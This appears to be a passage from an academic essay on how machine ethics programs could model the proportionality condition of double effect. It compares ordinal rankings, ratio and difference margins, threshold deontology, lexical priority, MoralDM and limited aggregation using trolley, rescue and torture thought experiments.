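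This pattern also appears in philosophical puzzles about preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. Someone who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may consider them equally good yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last, in which case "equally good" is not transitive.

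Another of the encyclopedia's examples, from Quinn, is closer to proportionality because it involves weighing a harm against a good at every step. A man has a device in his body with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, which increases his pain negligibly and earns him $10,000. He can never turn it down. Each step seems well worth taking for the money, but he may end up in such pain that he would gladly give back his whole fortune to return to 0.

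The standard repair comes from Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, who dropped the assumption that indifference is transitive. He described a class of rankings, called semiorders, and showed that they are in substance equivalent to a theory of utility with just noticeable differences, in which a difference in utility counts only if it is large enough to notice. In the simplest case the noticeable difference is a fixed amount δ. Applied to proportionality, with v(f) for the importance of f, this gives:

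f ≲ g if and only if v(f) ≤ v(g) + δ

Suppose δ is 1 and three injuries have importances of 5, 5.8 and 6.6. The third is proportional to the second, and the second to the first. But 6.6 is more than 5 + 1, so the third is not proportional to the first, and proportionality is therefore not transitive.

The numbers in this formula look like the utilities that an ordinal test was supposed to avoid, but a modeller does not have to start from them. He can define a semiorder by conditions on the relation "clearly more important than". In the usual modern formulation there are three:

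- Nothing is clearly more important than itself.
- If a is clearly more important than b, and c than d, then either a is clearly more important than d or c is clearly more important than b.
- If a is clearly more important than b, and b than c, then any other effect is either clearly less important than a or clearly more important than c.

A harm is then proportional to a good unless the harm is clearly more important than the good. The relation "clearly more important than" is still transitive, so the modeller keeps a usable ranking.

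Bonnemains and colleagues could drop the transitivity of ≲ without changing any of their verdicts, and both of their rules for sets would still work. The modeller would have to enter more of the rankings by hand, because the program could no longer derive one from two others.

Luce's repair does not cover effects that the modeller cannot rank at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that some pairs of concepts may be almost impossible to order. Under EachForOne, an act fails if one of its harms has no ranking against any of the goods, so the modeller's uncertainty is enough to prohibit the act.

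### Pairing each harm with its own good

A semiorder would not rule out the lorry driver's act either, because the fault is in the rule for comparing sets. A natural correction, which is in neither paper, is to prevent the same good from being matched with more than one harm. Under this pairing rule, an act is proportionate if the modeller can match every harm with a different good that is at least as important. Each fact must concern one person and one injury or benefit, since otherwise a modeller could make an act count as proportionate by splitting one good into several.

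The rule handles the earlier cases well. In the switch case, the one death pairs with one of the five lives saved, so the act passes. If the numbers are reversed, four of the five deaths are unpaired, so the act fails. The lorry driver's swerve fails because 999 deaths are unpaired. The lethal injection fails with or without the bruise because the death cannot pair with the relief of pain. Adding a harm never makes a failing act pass, and adding a good never makes a passing act fail.

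If the modeller can rank all the effects, a program can also check the rule easily. The program sorts the harms from worst to mildest and the goods from greatest to least, then compares the two lists line by line. An act that kills one person and breaks another's leg passes if it saves a third person's life and spares a fourth a broken leg. It fails if it spares the fourth person only a headache.

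An act passes the pairing rule if and only if it passes the net utility test, with a total of zero or more, for every choice of positive sizes that respects the ranking. If an act passes the pairing rule, each harm is no larger than the good it is paired with, so the harms cannot add up to more than the goods. If it fails, then at some level of importance there are more harms than goods at that level or above. A modeller could give all of those effects a size of about 1 and everything below them a size close to 0, and the harms would outweigh the goods.

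This makes the pairing rule very cautious. Suppose a rescuer pushes through a crowd to reach a drowning child and bruises five people on the way. One bruise can be paired with the child's life, but the other four cannot be paired with anything, so the rule forbids the rescue. Almost everyone would reject that verdict, but it follows from using only a ranking. If a bruise has a size of 1, the ranking requires only that a life be larger. A life could then have a size of 1,000 or of 3, and at 3 the five bruises would outweigh it. People know that 3 is absurd because they have a rough idea of how much more a life matters than a bruise, which a ranking leaves out.

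EachForOne correctly permits the rescue, since each bruise is proportional to the child's life. This suggests a compromise in which several harms may be paired with the same good if each is clearly less important than it, while harms of about the same importance as the good must each be paired with a different one. The rescuer could then bruise five people, and the lorry driver still could not kill a thousand. But if paralysis is clearly less important than death, the driver could paralyse a thousand people to save the pedestrian. Some limit on how many harms may be paired with one good seems necessary, and the ranking provides no basis for choosing it.

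The modeller could also rank combinations of effects, for example by ranking "five bruises" as less important than "one life". These judgements are still ordinal, but their number grows very quickly. Ten possible harms and ten possible goods yield more than a million pairs of combinations. To assess a particular act, the modeller needs to rank only one pair, all of the act's harms against all of its goods, but ranking that pair amounts to deciding whether the act is proportionate.

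### The Pareto principle

The HERA library includes a principle that needs even less information than a ranking. It takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who argued that social scientists should limit themselves to ordinal comparisons because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Lindner and colleagues use only the sign of each utility, which shows whether a consequence is good or bad. One option dominates another if three conditions hold:

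1. It has every good consequence that the other has.
2. It has a good consequence that the other lacks, or it avoids a bad consequence that the other has.
3. It has no bad consequence that the other lacks.

The Pareto principle permits an option unless some available alternative dominates it.

In the switch case, the five survive if the switch is turned, and the one survives if it isn't. Each option lacks the other's good consequence, so neither dominates, and the principle permits both. In the overloaded boat case, throwing the biggest man overboard saves the other three and causes no extra death, so it dominates refraining, and the principle forbids the crew to refrain.

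The Pareto principle would be far too lenient as a proportionality condition, because it always permits an option with a good consequence that no alternative shares, however trivial that good is. It would permit a driver to swerve a trolley away from a rare wildflower and into a workman, because the flower survives only if he swerves. The principle can also permit an option that has no such good. Lindner and colleagues model a robot that must either kill three people or bake a cake, and in one version they consider, deaths and cakes are both bad. The principle then permits the killing, because baking produces a cake, which is a bad consequence that killing lacks.

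A condition that the act make nobody worse off, like the rule Bentzen prefers for most civilian robots, would be far too strict. It would forbid turning the switch, since the man on the side track would otherwise have lived. Double effect exists mainly for cases in which a good act leaves someone worse off. If the proportionality condition ruled out all of these, there would be almost no cases left in which the means condition mattered. Those left would include the boat case, because the biggest man was going to drown anyway, and some operations in which a patient loses a limb but keeps his life. HERA cannot yet identify such operations. Lindner and colleagues list as a limitation that their models do not represent the affected people explicitly, so a program cannot determine whether a person who is harmed also receives a benefit that outweighs the harm.

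Lindner and colleagues include the Pareto principle partly because a psychological study, in which Lindner and Bentzen took part, found that it disagrees with the utilitarian principle in exactly the cases people rate as morally difficult. They do not offer it as a test of proportionality.

The principle also forbids some acts that a necessity clause would forbid. The Freiburg models of double effect have no such clause. If the bystander has a working brake, braking saves all six people, so it dominates turning the switch, and the principle forbids turning the switch. But if braking would bruise a passenger, it has a bad consequence that turning the switch lacks. Braking then no longer dominates, and it is again permissible for the bystander to turn the switch and kill the man on the side track.

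## The view that good must exceed harm by a margin

Under a net utility test, an act that kills 100 people as a side effect is proportionate if it saves 101. Someone can accept these numbers and still think that one extra life is not a grave enough reason to cause a hundred deaths. A threshold test addresses this objection by requiring the good to exceed the harm by a stated margin. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's γ is such a margin, but in their trolley simulations it equals only half a death, so when whole lives are at stake, their test allows everything the net utility test would.

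### Differences and ratios

A modeller can state the margin as a difference or as a ratio. If the good and the harm are both written as positive numbers, the tests are:

- Difference margin: good − harm > γ
- Ratio margin: good ÷ harm > k

Suppose that γ is 3, k is 2 and each life counts as 1.

| Deaths caused | Lives saved | Difference | Ratio | Difference margin | Ratio margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
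| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Passes | Passes |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Fails | Passes |
| 100 | 103 | 3 | 1.03 | Fails | Fails |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | 1.01 | Passes | Fails |

The act that causes 100 deaths narrowly fails the difference margin, since saving 104 people would be enough. It would have to save 201 to pass the ratio margin.

With these values, both margins require saving more than six lives when three people die. The difference margin is stricter for fewer deaths and the ratio margin for more. At 1,000 deaths, the difference margin requires saving 1,004 lives and the ratio margin 2,001. A difference margin therefore gives little protection against large harms, where a slight surplus seems least adequate. It is also too strict when little is at stake, because no benefit of 3 or less can pass, even if it comes with no harm. If curing a headache has a value of 2 and the pill's bitter taste is a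 harm of 0.1, taking the pill fails the difference margin. It easily passes the ratio margin, since the benefit is 20 times the harm.

The switch case is consistent with a margin defined either as a ratio or as a fixed surplus. Uzan (2020), writing about proportionality in war, takes a ratio from it and supposes that a country may kill 10,000 innocent people to prevent 50,000 deaths. A required surplus of four lives would instead let the country kill 10,000 people to save 10,004. Few people would accept that, but the switch case does not rule it out. It also does not show that five is the minimum, since people who approve of turning the switch to save five might also approve of turning it to save three.

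The verdict under a difference margin also depends on how the modeller divides up what someone does. Suppose a commander can order ten strikes, each killing one bystander and saving three people, and the required surplus is more than 2 but no more than 20. Each strike has a surplus of 2 and fails the test. Counted as a single operation, the strikes kill ten people and save thirty, so the surplus is 20 and the operation passes. The ratio of people saved to people killed is 3 either way. A program that judges whole plans, like the one from Freiburg, would therefore need a rule about where a plan begins and ends to use a difference margin sensibly.

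### What the margins assume about units

The margin γ is in the same units as the utilities. If a modeller multiplies every utility by ten, the surplus in the switch case rises from 4 to 40, and a γ of 3 becomes trivial unless he multiplies it by ten as well. The margin k has no units, so it can stay the same. But both margins require the good and the harm to be measured on one scale. If the harm is civilian deaths and the good is the safety of an ammunition factory, a k of 2 can't be applied until someone decides how many lives the factory is worth.

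Whether an act meets a ratio margin also depends on which gains and losses the modeller cancels out before dividing. Suppose a flood barrier brings benefits of 9 and harms of 4, a ratio of 2.25. The builder also pays a landowner 5 for access. If the modeller counts the payment as both a harm to the builder and a benefit to the landowner, the totals become 14 and 9 and the ratio falls to about 1.56, so the barrier can fail a ratio test that it would otherwise pass. Benefits exceed harms by 5 with or without the payment.

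Another way to write the ratio margin is good > k × harm. This avoids dividing by zero when an act does no harm, and it shows that the ratio margin is a net utility test in which every harm counts k times. A programmer could add it to the HERA library by multiplying the utilities of harms by k. When the goods and harms are of different kinds, the modeller could get the same result by choosing different utilities. The modeller needs k only when the same kind of thing is on both sides. With a k of 2, for example, a life taken counts for twice as much as a life saved.

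### A higher ratio for means

Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine allows harm as a means if the good exceeds it by a second, higher margin. *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn 1989) also replaces the distinction between means and side effects with one between direct and indirect agency.

In harmful direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement at least partly causes their harm, as when a bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve. In harmful indirect agency, the agent does not intend to involve the victims in this way, or the involvement he intends does not contribute to their harm, as when a bomber attacks a military target near civilians.

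Quinn's test concerns the victim's involvement, so it applies whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. This rules out the excuse that only the heavy man's weight, and not his death, stops the trolley, because the bystander still puts him on the track in order to use him there. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, explains why the doctrine needs a repair of this kind. If agents intend only what is strictly necessary for their ends, the traditional version becomes "limitlessly permissive". He also criticises Quinn's solution. Still, Quinn's definition would help the Freiburg planning program, whose means clause permits the push if the modeller records the man's position and his death as separate facts. Under that definition, the program would have to check whether the plan works without the man on the track.

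Quinn treats direct agency as harder to justify because it involves an offensive presumption "that the victim is available for one's purposes". This explains why the justification must be stronger, but not how much stronger it must be.

A programmer could write the distinction as two ratios, a low one for side effects and a high one for means:

good > (k_side × harm through indirect agency) + (k_means × harm through direct agency)

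Suppose k_side is 2 and k_means is 50. Turning the switch to save five people passes, because 5 is more than 2, but pushing the man to save five fails, because 5 is less than 50. Pushing him would have to save more than 50 people to pass, or more than 52 if it also killed a passer-by as a side effect.

The traditional prohibition is the limit of this formula as k_means grows without bound. A push that kills one man and saves n people, with no other harm, passes only if n is greater than k_means, so for any given n, a large enough k_means forbids the push. But any finite k_means still permits some pushes. If k_means is a million, the bystander may push the man to save a million and one people. A programmer who wants an absolute prohibition therefore needs a separate clause that forbids the act outright, which is how the existing programs treat means.

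As k_means grows without limit, the formula also forbids bruising someone as a means to saving a city, because even a tiny harm multiplied by k_means eventually exceeds any benefit. Most defenders of the doctrine would want to restrict the high ratio to serious harms. They would also need a necessity clause. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), which builds on Quinn's distinction, includes one in its statement of the doctrine, which covers cases where the harm is the smallest that will achieve the good.

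### Threshold deontology

Any finite value of k_means makes the view a form of threshold deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong in themselves, even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists accept such constraints but think they may be broken when enough is at stake. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) uses the example of the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who adopted the position in 1989. Moore holds that nobody may torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to save some larger number. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that the threshold for deliberately killing an innocent person might be the deaths of fifty people.

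A threshold for killing one person does not determine the threshold for killing two. If Nagel's figure of fifty means a surplus of 49 lives, an agent may kill two people to save 51. If it means a ratio of fifty to one, the agent may kill two only if doing so saves 100.

In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, the legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina (2010) propose using mathematical threshold functions to decide whether an act or a legal rule may infringe a moral constraint. They aim to keep the precision of economic analysis while making it respect such constraints. In a reply to critics, Zamir and Medina (2011) list the areas where they tried the method, including contract law, free speech and the fight against terrorism.

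In general, a threshold function can be additive or multiplicative. An additive function requires the benefit minus the harm to exceed a fixed amount, and a multiplicative one requires the benefit to exceed a multiple of the harm. These are the difference and ratio margins again, now applied to acts that a constraint would otherwise forbid. A modeller can also combine them:

good > k × harm + T

Here T is a fixed price for breaking the constraint at all, and k makes the price rise with the harm.

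Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that functions like these can match people's moral judgements. People might think that killing ten innocent people is justified only if it saves ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. They might also accept using a bomb that killed 10 million people and saved the whole human race of 7 billion, which the same ratio would forbid because 7 billion to 10 million is only 700 to 1. Wonnell concludes that no linear rule fits both judgements.

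The combined function does fit both judgements. If k is 600 and T is 4,000, killing ten people requires saving just over 10,000, and killing 10 million requires saving just over 6 billion. However, anyone free to choose two numbers can usually fit two judgements. Oddly, these numbers also mean that killing one person requires saving more than 4,600, while killing ten requires saving only about 1,000 per death. Someone could also defend the simple ratio by arguing that human extinction would be worse than 7 billion deaths, because it would prevent all future lives. Wonnell's other worry is harder to answer. He thinks governments could abuse such a system because it leaves so much freedom to decide which acts are constrained and when the constraints can be overridden. A second adjustable number adds to that freedom.

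### Where to draw the line

In later work, Alexander asks whether the threshold for killing is 2 lives saved, or 20, 200 or 2,000, and why. Ellis (1992) develops this objection at length in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. He imagines terrorists who will blow up a plane unless he murders someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, and Ellis argues that any point the deontologist chooses for the change will be arbitrary.

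Ellis's reason is that the two sides of the comparison have nothing in common. Deontology holds that murder is wrong for reasons other than its consequences, but the case for committing it in this example rests entirely on its consequences. He contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit on an empty road to get a heart attack patient to hospital. People may disagree about when speeding is excusable, but they know what sort of reasons to look for, because both the limit and the exception are about the risk of death or injury.

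If k_side, one of the two ratios in the formula, compares lives with lives, it resembles the speeding case, and a modeller may be able to justify it. For example, if commanders tend to foresee only half of the civilian deaths they cause, a k_side of 2 keeps the actual deaths from outnumbering the lives saved. But this only corrects for bad estimates. Someone who objects to killing 100 people to save 103 even when the numbers are certain needs another reason, perhaps that the 100 were in no danger until the agent acted. That reason concerns what the agent does to them rather than how good the outcome is, so Ellis's problem arises again.

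Some deontologists reply that a wise person can judge where the line falls without a formula. Ellis dismisses this as "little more than bluff and rhetoric" unless they can say what the wise person would be considering. A more popular reply is that the threshold is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet many men are clearly bald. Ellis accepts that wrongness might fade gradually in the same way. He suggests that between Act 56 and Act 57 there could be an act that saves 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. But he points out that placing the change roughly between 50 and 60 needs as much justification as placing it at 57. The vague boundary between red and orange has a definite place on the spectrum because people agree on how to use the words. Ellis denies that agreement could settle a moral boundary, because people must be able to criticise the morality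 of their own group.

Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, defends thresholds based on agreement and replaces the single threshold with a range. In Ellis's series, murder might be wrong below Act 50, optional from Act 50 to Act 100, and obligatory beyond that. Averaging a community's considered judgements would set both ends of the range, which might differ between cultures. Cook does not consider this arbitrary, because threshold deontology is meant to give structure to common-sense morality.

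This would give a programmer numbers that describe what a community thinks, but it would not show whether the community is right, which was Ellis's point. Cook doubts that there is one correct answer for every culture, and many deontologists would find that hard to accept. Cook also excludes the judgements of absolutists and strict consequentialists as contrary to common sense, so the average partly reflects that choice.

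Ellis's own solution is to model this part of morality on law. A law against murder with an exception for emergencies would have an aim, and lawmakers could use that aim to work out roughly where the limit should be. Within that range, they could pick a number, as they do for speed limits. A hospital or an army could choose k for its machines in the same way. This solution has a serious drawback for a deontologist, though, because it gives up the idea that murder is wrong in itself.

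### What happens at the line

Any true-or-false test has a threshold. Under the net utility test, acts near the threshold do about as much good as harm, so a wrong verdict there makes little difference. With a k_means of 50, however, killing one person to save 50 fails and killing one to save 51 passes. An agent who obeys the test in the first case lets 50 people die instead of one.

Alexander uses several cases to show how strange such a threshold can be. In one that Cook quotes, the threshold for torturing an innocent person is 100 lives, and a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs in different places. The police torture his innocent mother until he reveals the location of one hostage. Now only 99 are in danger, so the police must stop. Alexander objects that the torture has in effect saved one person, that saving one person could never have justified it, and that the other hostages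 served only as counterweights.

Cook replies that the police may continue, because the whole course of torture will save 100 people. If the terrorist was never going to reveal more than fifty locations, the torture was wrong from the start. This removes the paradox, but it makes the verdict depend on the past. Police who have already saved one hostage may go on torturing the mother to save the other 99, while police who arrive to find 99 hostages must not begin.

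In Alexander's second case there are only 99 hostages, so the police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb. This puts 100 lives at risk, so they may torture the mother, and everyone survives. The man may be better off, since the explosion might otherwise have injured him. Cook accepts that luring him makes the torture permissible but argues that the luring is wrong, because it uses him as a means to torturing someone else. To detect this wrong, a program would have to evaluate the luring as well as the torture.

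A third case again has 100 hostages, but the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister. To save 100 people, they may torture one person but not two, and Alexander asks which sibling they have wronged. A ratio margin of 100 compares the total harm with the total good, so it forbids torturing both but doesn't identify which sibling was wronged. Someone who thinks of constraints as rights held by particular people will probably find this unsatisfactory.

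A sliding threshold varies with the seriousness of the wrong. Cook suggests that saving a few lives might justify a lie but not a murder. A ratio margin varies in this way automatically. If k_means is 50, a lie that does 1 unit of harm needs more than 50 units of good, while a killing that does 1,000 units needs more than 50,000. A sliding threshold avoids requiring the same amount of good for every wrong, but the verdict on each wrong still changes abruptly at the threshold for that wrong.

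### Small benefits to many people

Samantha Brennan proposed in 1995 that a large enough total benefit should not be sufficient to override a right. As Cook describes her account, benefits count towards the total only if each beneficiary has some minimum at stake, and at least one beneficiary must stand to lose as much as the person whose right the agent infringes. Preventing minor headaches could therefore not justify a murder, however many people would benefit.

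Cook objects that the second requirement creates a new jump. Suppose a million people will each lose a thumb unless someone cuts off one person's arm. Brennan's account forbids cutting off the arm, because none of the million stands to lose as much as an arm. If one more person is going to lose an arm, the thumbs can count, provided a thumb meets the minimum.

Cook would count even a headache as a weak reason for killing someone, but grants that headaches alone would probably never be enough. Under a ratio margin, these two claims cannot both be true if every headache has the same positive size. For example, if a death is as bad as a million headaches and k_means is 50, an agent may kill one person to prevent just over 50 million headaches.

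## The view that some goods outrank others whatever the numbers

Suppose a factory can make a medicine that will spare a million people a headache, but the fumes will kill one person who lives nearby. The death is a side effect, so the means condition does not rule the act out. If each headache has a utility of −1 and the death has a utility of −500,000, the total is 500,000, so the act passes the net utility test. A lower utility for the death only raises the number of headaches that must be spared, and many people think that no number could justify the death.

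People who hold that no number of headaches can outweigh a death usually argue that the headaches belong to different people, so even if a million people have one, none of them faces anything comparable to dying. A defender of adding up the harms will reply that the last headache hurts as much as the first, so it should add as much to the total.

### One level at a time

A lexical test sorts effects into levels, with the most important kind of good at level 1. For each level i, the program calculates:

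N_i = goods at level i − harms at level i

The act passes if the first nonzero N_i is positive, so lower levels only break ties. The modeller still needs utilities within each level, but never has to compare a life with a headache.

| Act | Level 1: lives | Level 2: injury and pain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory kills one person and prevents a million headaches | −1 | +1,000,000 | Fails |
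| The bystander turns the switch | +4 | 0 | Passes |
| The rescuer bruises five people to reach a drowning child | +1 | −5 | Passes |
| The lorry driver kills a thousand people to save a pedestrian | −999 | 0 | Fails |
| The surgeon removes the cancerous womb, which also ends the woman's pain | 0 | Positive | Passes |

These verdicts are better than those of the ordinal tests, because the pairing rule wrongly prohibited the rescuer from acting and EachForOne wrongly permitted the lorry driver's swerve.

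A net utility test can give the same verdicts as a ranking with a top level if the number of people affected is limited. Suppose the model contains only headaches and deaths, at most eight billion people can have a headache, and each headache has a utility of −1. Giving each death a utility below −8 billion then always produces the same verdict as ranking deaths above headaches.

Injuries between a headache and a death are harder to assign to a level. If paralysis belongs to level 2, the lorry driver may paralyse a million people to save one pedestrian. Moving paralysis up to level 1 avoids this, but the same problem then arises for the next injury down, perhaps the loss of a leg. Wherever the modeller draws the boundary, one case of the mildest injury above it outranks a million cases of the worst injury below it, even if the two injuries are almost equally bad.

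### Fields of facts

Bonnemains and colleagues built a ranking of this kind into the model that they tested on the drone dilemma. They assign each fact to a field, such as "human" or "goods", and rank the fields. If the human field ranks higher, two things follow:

- Any good fact about humans is preferable to any good fact about goods.
- Any bad fact about goods is preferable to any bad fact about humans.

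They describe this as close to a lexicographic preference, and use it where they cannot compare two facts directly.

With the field order, their utilitarian principle allows shielding the civilians and rules out attacking the missile launcher; otherwise it does not settle which to choose. Their double effect model does not use the field order. If a strict field order also governed proportionality, the attack would fail that condition under both of their rules for sets.

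Bonnemains and colleagues admit that the order is subjective and could lead to questionable conclusions, because the higher field takes precedence "whatever the magnitude of facts". Their model treats "humans harmed" as a single fact, whether it describes a massacre or one grazed knee. Read literally, the order ranks the loss of every factory an army has as preferable to the grazed knee. A modeller could soften this by adding the lives that the factories protect, which are also human facts.

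Fields sort facts by subject, not by severity, so they cannot settle the headache case, in which both the death and the headaches are harms to humans. The modeller would have to split the human field by severity, and would again have to decide which part paralysis belongs in.

### Ranking plans by their worst violation

A program by Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster (2016) ranks whole plans instead of effects. The modeller lists ethical concerns in order of seriousness, for example that killing is worse than stealing and stealing is worse than lying. As Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, sets out the rule, one plan is worse than another in any of these situations:

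- It violates a concern and the other plan violates none.
- Leaving aside the concerns that both plans violate, its worst violation is more serious than the other plan's.
- Their worst violations are equally serious, but it violates more concerns.

In her example, an aircraft at an airport has three options. Turning left will damage the aircraft and some airport hardware. Turning right will damage the aircraft and risk hitting people, and continuing will risk a collision with a manned aircraft. The program chooses to turn left. Both turns damage the aircraft, so the program ignores that violation and compares the damage to hardware with the danger to people.

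Dennis and her colleagues also used model checking, which explores every possible run of a program within set limits. They checked that the aircraft always chose the least unethical plan available, and that it landed on a road only when it had no field to land in. These checks show that the program follows its ranking, but they don't test whether the ranking is right.

As a proportionality test, the rule would stop the factory no matter how many headaches the medicine prevented, as long as killing ranks above leaving people in pain. But it counts violated concerns rather than victims. If "do not kill" is a single concern, and letting the five die also violates it, the rule doesn't favour saving the five in the switch case, because both options violate the same concern. A modeller could make the rule count lives by entering a separate concern for each person.

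The aircraft example also gives no probability of hitting anyone, and Dennis lists reasoning about risk as a topic for future work. Risk is a serious problem for any strict ranking because almost every act has some chance of killing someone. If the smallest chance of a death outranks every lesser good, nobody may drive to a chemist for a headache pill. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for absolutist theories in 2006, and Michael Huemer raised it for lexical priority in 2010. An obvious remedy is to ignore any chance below some limit, such as one in a million. But if a million people each made a drive just under that limit, together they would cause about one death and cure a million headaches, which is the exchange the ranking was supposed to forbid. Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach replied in 2019 that absolutists can handle risk with ordinary expected utility theory.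 One way is to let each additional headache add less to the total, so that the total never reaches the badness of a death. Then no number of headaches outweighs a certain death, but curing one headache can outweigh a tiny chance of causing a death. However, this makes a headache count for less when more people have one, and it can still permit each of the million drives when judged alone but forbid them as a group.

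### MoralDM and sacred values

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues at Northwestern University wrote a program called MoralDM to predict what people will decide, rather than to work out what they should decide (*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, 2008). They based it on psychological research into sacred values (also called protected values), which people refuse to trade off whatever the consequences.

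The main example in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, is a convoy taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a larger camp instead would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants in the original psychological study tended not to divert it. A lexical test that ranks lives highest would favour diverting it, for a net gain of 900 lives. The participants judged differently because, as the paper explains, sacred values concern acts rather than outcomes. In this case, people treat not causing a death as sacred, rather than keeping as many people alive as possible.

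MoralDM adds up the utilities of each option and then applies one of three rules:

- If no sacred value is involved, it chooses the option with the higher total.
- If a sacred value is involved and the totals are close, it chooses the option that does not violate that value.
- If a sacred value is involved and the totals differ by an order of magnitude, it chooses the option with the higher total.

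Under the last rule, a large enough difference overrides a sacred value, so MoralDM is closer to a threshold test than to a lexical one. The program treats two totals A and B as close if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|), where k lies between 0 and 1. It raises k when a sacred value is involved, which makes it less sensitive to differences between the totals.

The worked example does not follow from the formulas as printed. Diverting the convoy has a total of 900 and leaving it alone has a total of −900. Dehghani and colleagues start with a k of 0, add an adjustment of 1 and conclude that the totals are close. But their formula for the adjustment gives 0 when k is 0. Even with a k of 1, the totals differ by 1,800, and the rule counts them as close only if they differ by at most 900. Taken literally, the formulas would have led the program to divert the convoy. Indirect harm also makes the program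 more sensitive to numbers in one of the two papers and less sensitive in the other.

The program also has a module that reasons by analogy with cases it has already decided. If the module and the rules give different answers, the program follows the rules. Dehghani and colleagues tested the program on scenarios from published experiments and counted a decision as correct if it matched the participants' reported choice.

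| Test | Whole program | Rules alone | Analogy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 scenarios from two psychological studies | 8 correct | At least the 3 that analogy missed | 5 correct |
| All 12 scenarios from one of those studies | 11 correct | 8 correct | 11 correct |

The researchers encoded eight of the 12 scenarios by hand because the language software could not translate them. In a further experiment, they varied the number of stored cases from one to seven. As the number grew, the analogy module gave more correct answers, while its share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, not a statistically significant change. The module compares each new case with every stored one, a method that Blass and Forbus, in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, call computationally intractable.

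MoralDM scored eight out of eight on the scenarios, but in all of them the participants had preferred the option with the lower total utility, so a program that always chose that option would have got the same score. The scenarios therefore cannot show whether MoralDM overrides a sacred value at the point where people do.

### Claims that are close enough to count

Many people think that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death, but that no number of headaches can. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, uses these judgements to introduce limited aggregation, the view that smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough compared with it. Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities likewise excludes small gains and losses when much more is at stake for other people.

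Kamm's principle differs from a lexical test when each option saves the same number of lives. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. The sore throat breaks the tie under a lexical test, as pain relief did in the cancer case, but is irrelevant under Kamm's principle.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. On this view, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to be helped, and claims compete if the rescuer cannot satisfy them all. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off the person would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. The rescuer should choose the option that satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

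One rationale appeals to what a person could decently want for himself. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* summarises Voorhoeve's reasoning that nobody may prefer saving his own finger to saving another person's life. If each person with a minor injury ought to give way to the dying person, it makes sense that a crowd of them should too.

These principles concern whom to rescue, while proportionality concerns harms that the agent causes. Tomlin warns that even someone who would let one person die to prevent enough headaches need not think it permissible to kill for the same purpose. Still, a modeller can adapt Voorhoeve's principle by treating each benefit of an act as a claim in its favour and each harm as a claim against it. Suppose a death has a strength of 1,000, paralysis 500, and a bruise or a headache 1, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the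 strongest claim on the other side. The factory then fails and the rescuer may push through the crowd, because headaches and bruises are too weak to be relevant when a death is on the other side. The lorry driver may not paralyse a thousand people to save one, because paralysis is strong enough to be relevant. This test gives EachForOne the limit it lacked on how many harms one good can justify.

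The limit is abrupt. Eleven claims of strength 100 outweigh a death, but a billion claims of strength 99 do not. Ellis demands a reason for putting a threshold in one place rather than another, so that demand applies here too.

### Tomlin's mixed groups

Philosophers usually test limited aggregation on groups in which everyone faces the same harm. Tomlin's objection concerns mixed groups, and it starts from an ambiguity in the phrase "strongest competing claim". The phrase could mean the strongest claim on the other side, which he calls Anchor by Competition, or the strongest claim on either side, which he calls Anchor by Strength.

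Tomlin uses deaths, severe impairments and mild impairments to illustrate the trouble. In his cases, severe impairment is relevant to death and mild impairment to severe impairment, but mild impairment is not relevant to death. If the cut-off is again a tenth, strengths of 1,000 for death, 101 for severe impairment and 20 for mild impairment fit this pattern, though these numbers are not Tomlin's.

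A lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from mild impairment or 10 people from severe impairment. Under Anchor by Strength, the totals are 2,000 and 1,010, so the crew should save the 100. Then the crew learns that someone in the larger group is dying. The mild impairments are now too weak to count beside a death, so the totals become 1,000 and 1,010, and the crew should save the 10 instead. The dying person's presence has made his own group less worth saving. In the same way, an act that severely impaired 10 people as a side effect could be permissible if it spared 100 people a mild impairment, but impermissible if it also saved a life.

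Anchor by Competition avoids that result but treats equal claims unequally. Suppose an act kills one person and saves 10 from severe impairment, and passes with 1,010 for it and 1,000 against. Now suppose it also mildly impairs one person and saves a billion others from mild impairment. The one mild impairment counts against the act because the strongest claim opposing it is a severe impairment, but the billion don't count in the act's favor because a death opposes them. The act therefore fails, with 1,020 against it and 1,010 for it.

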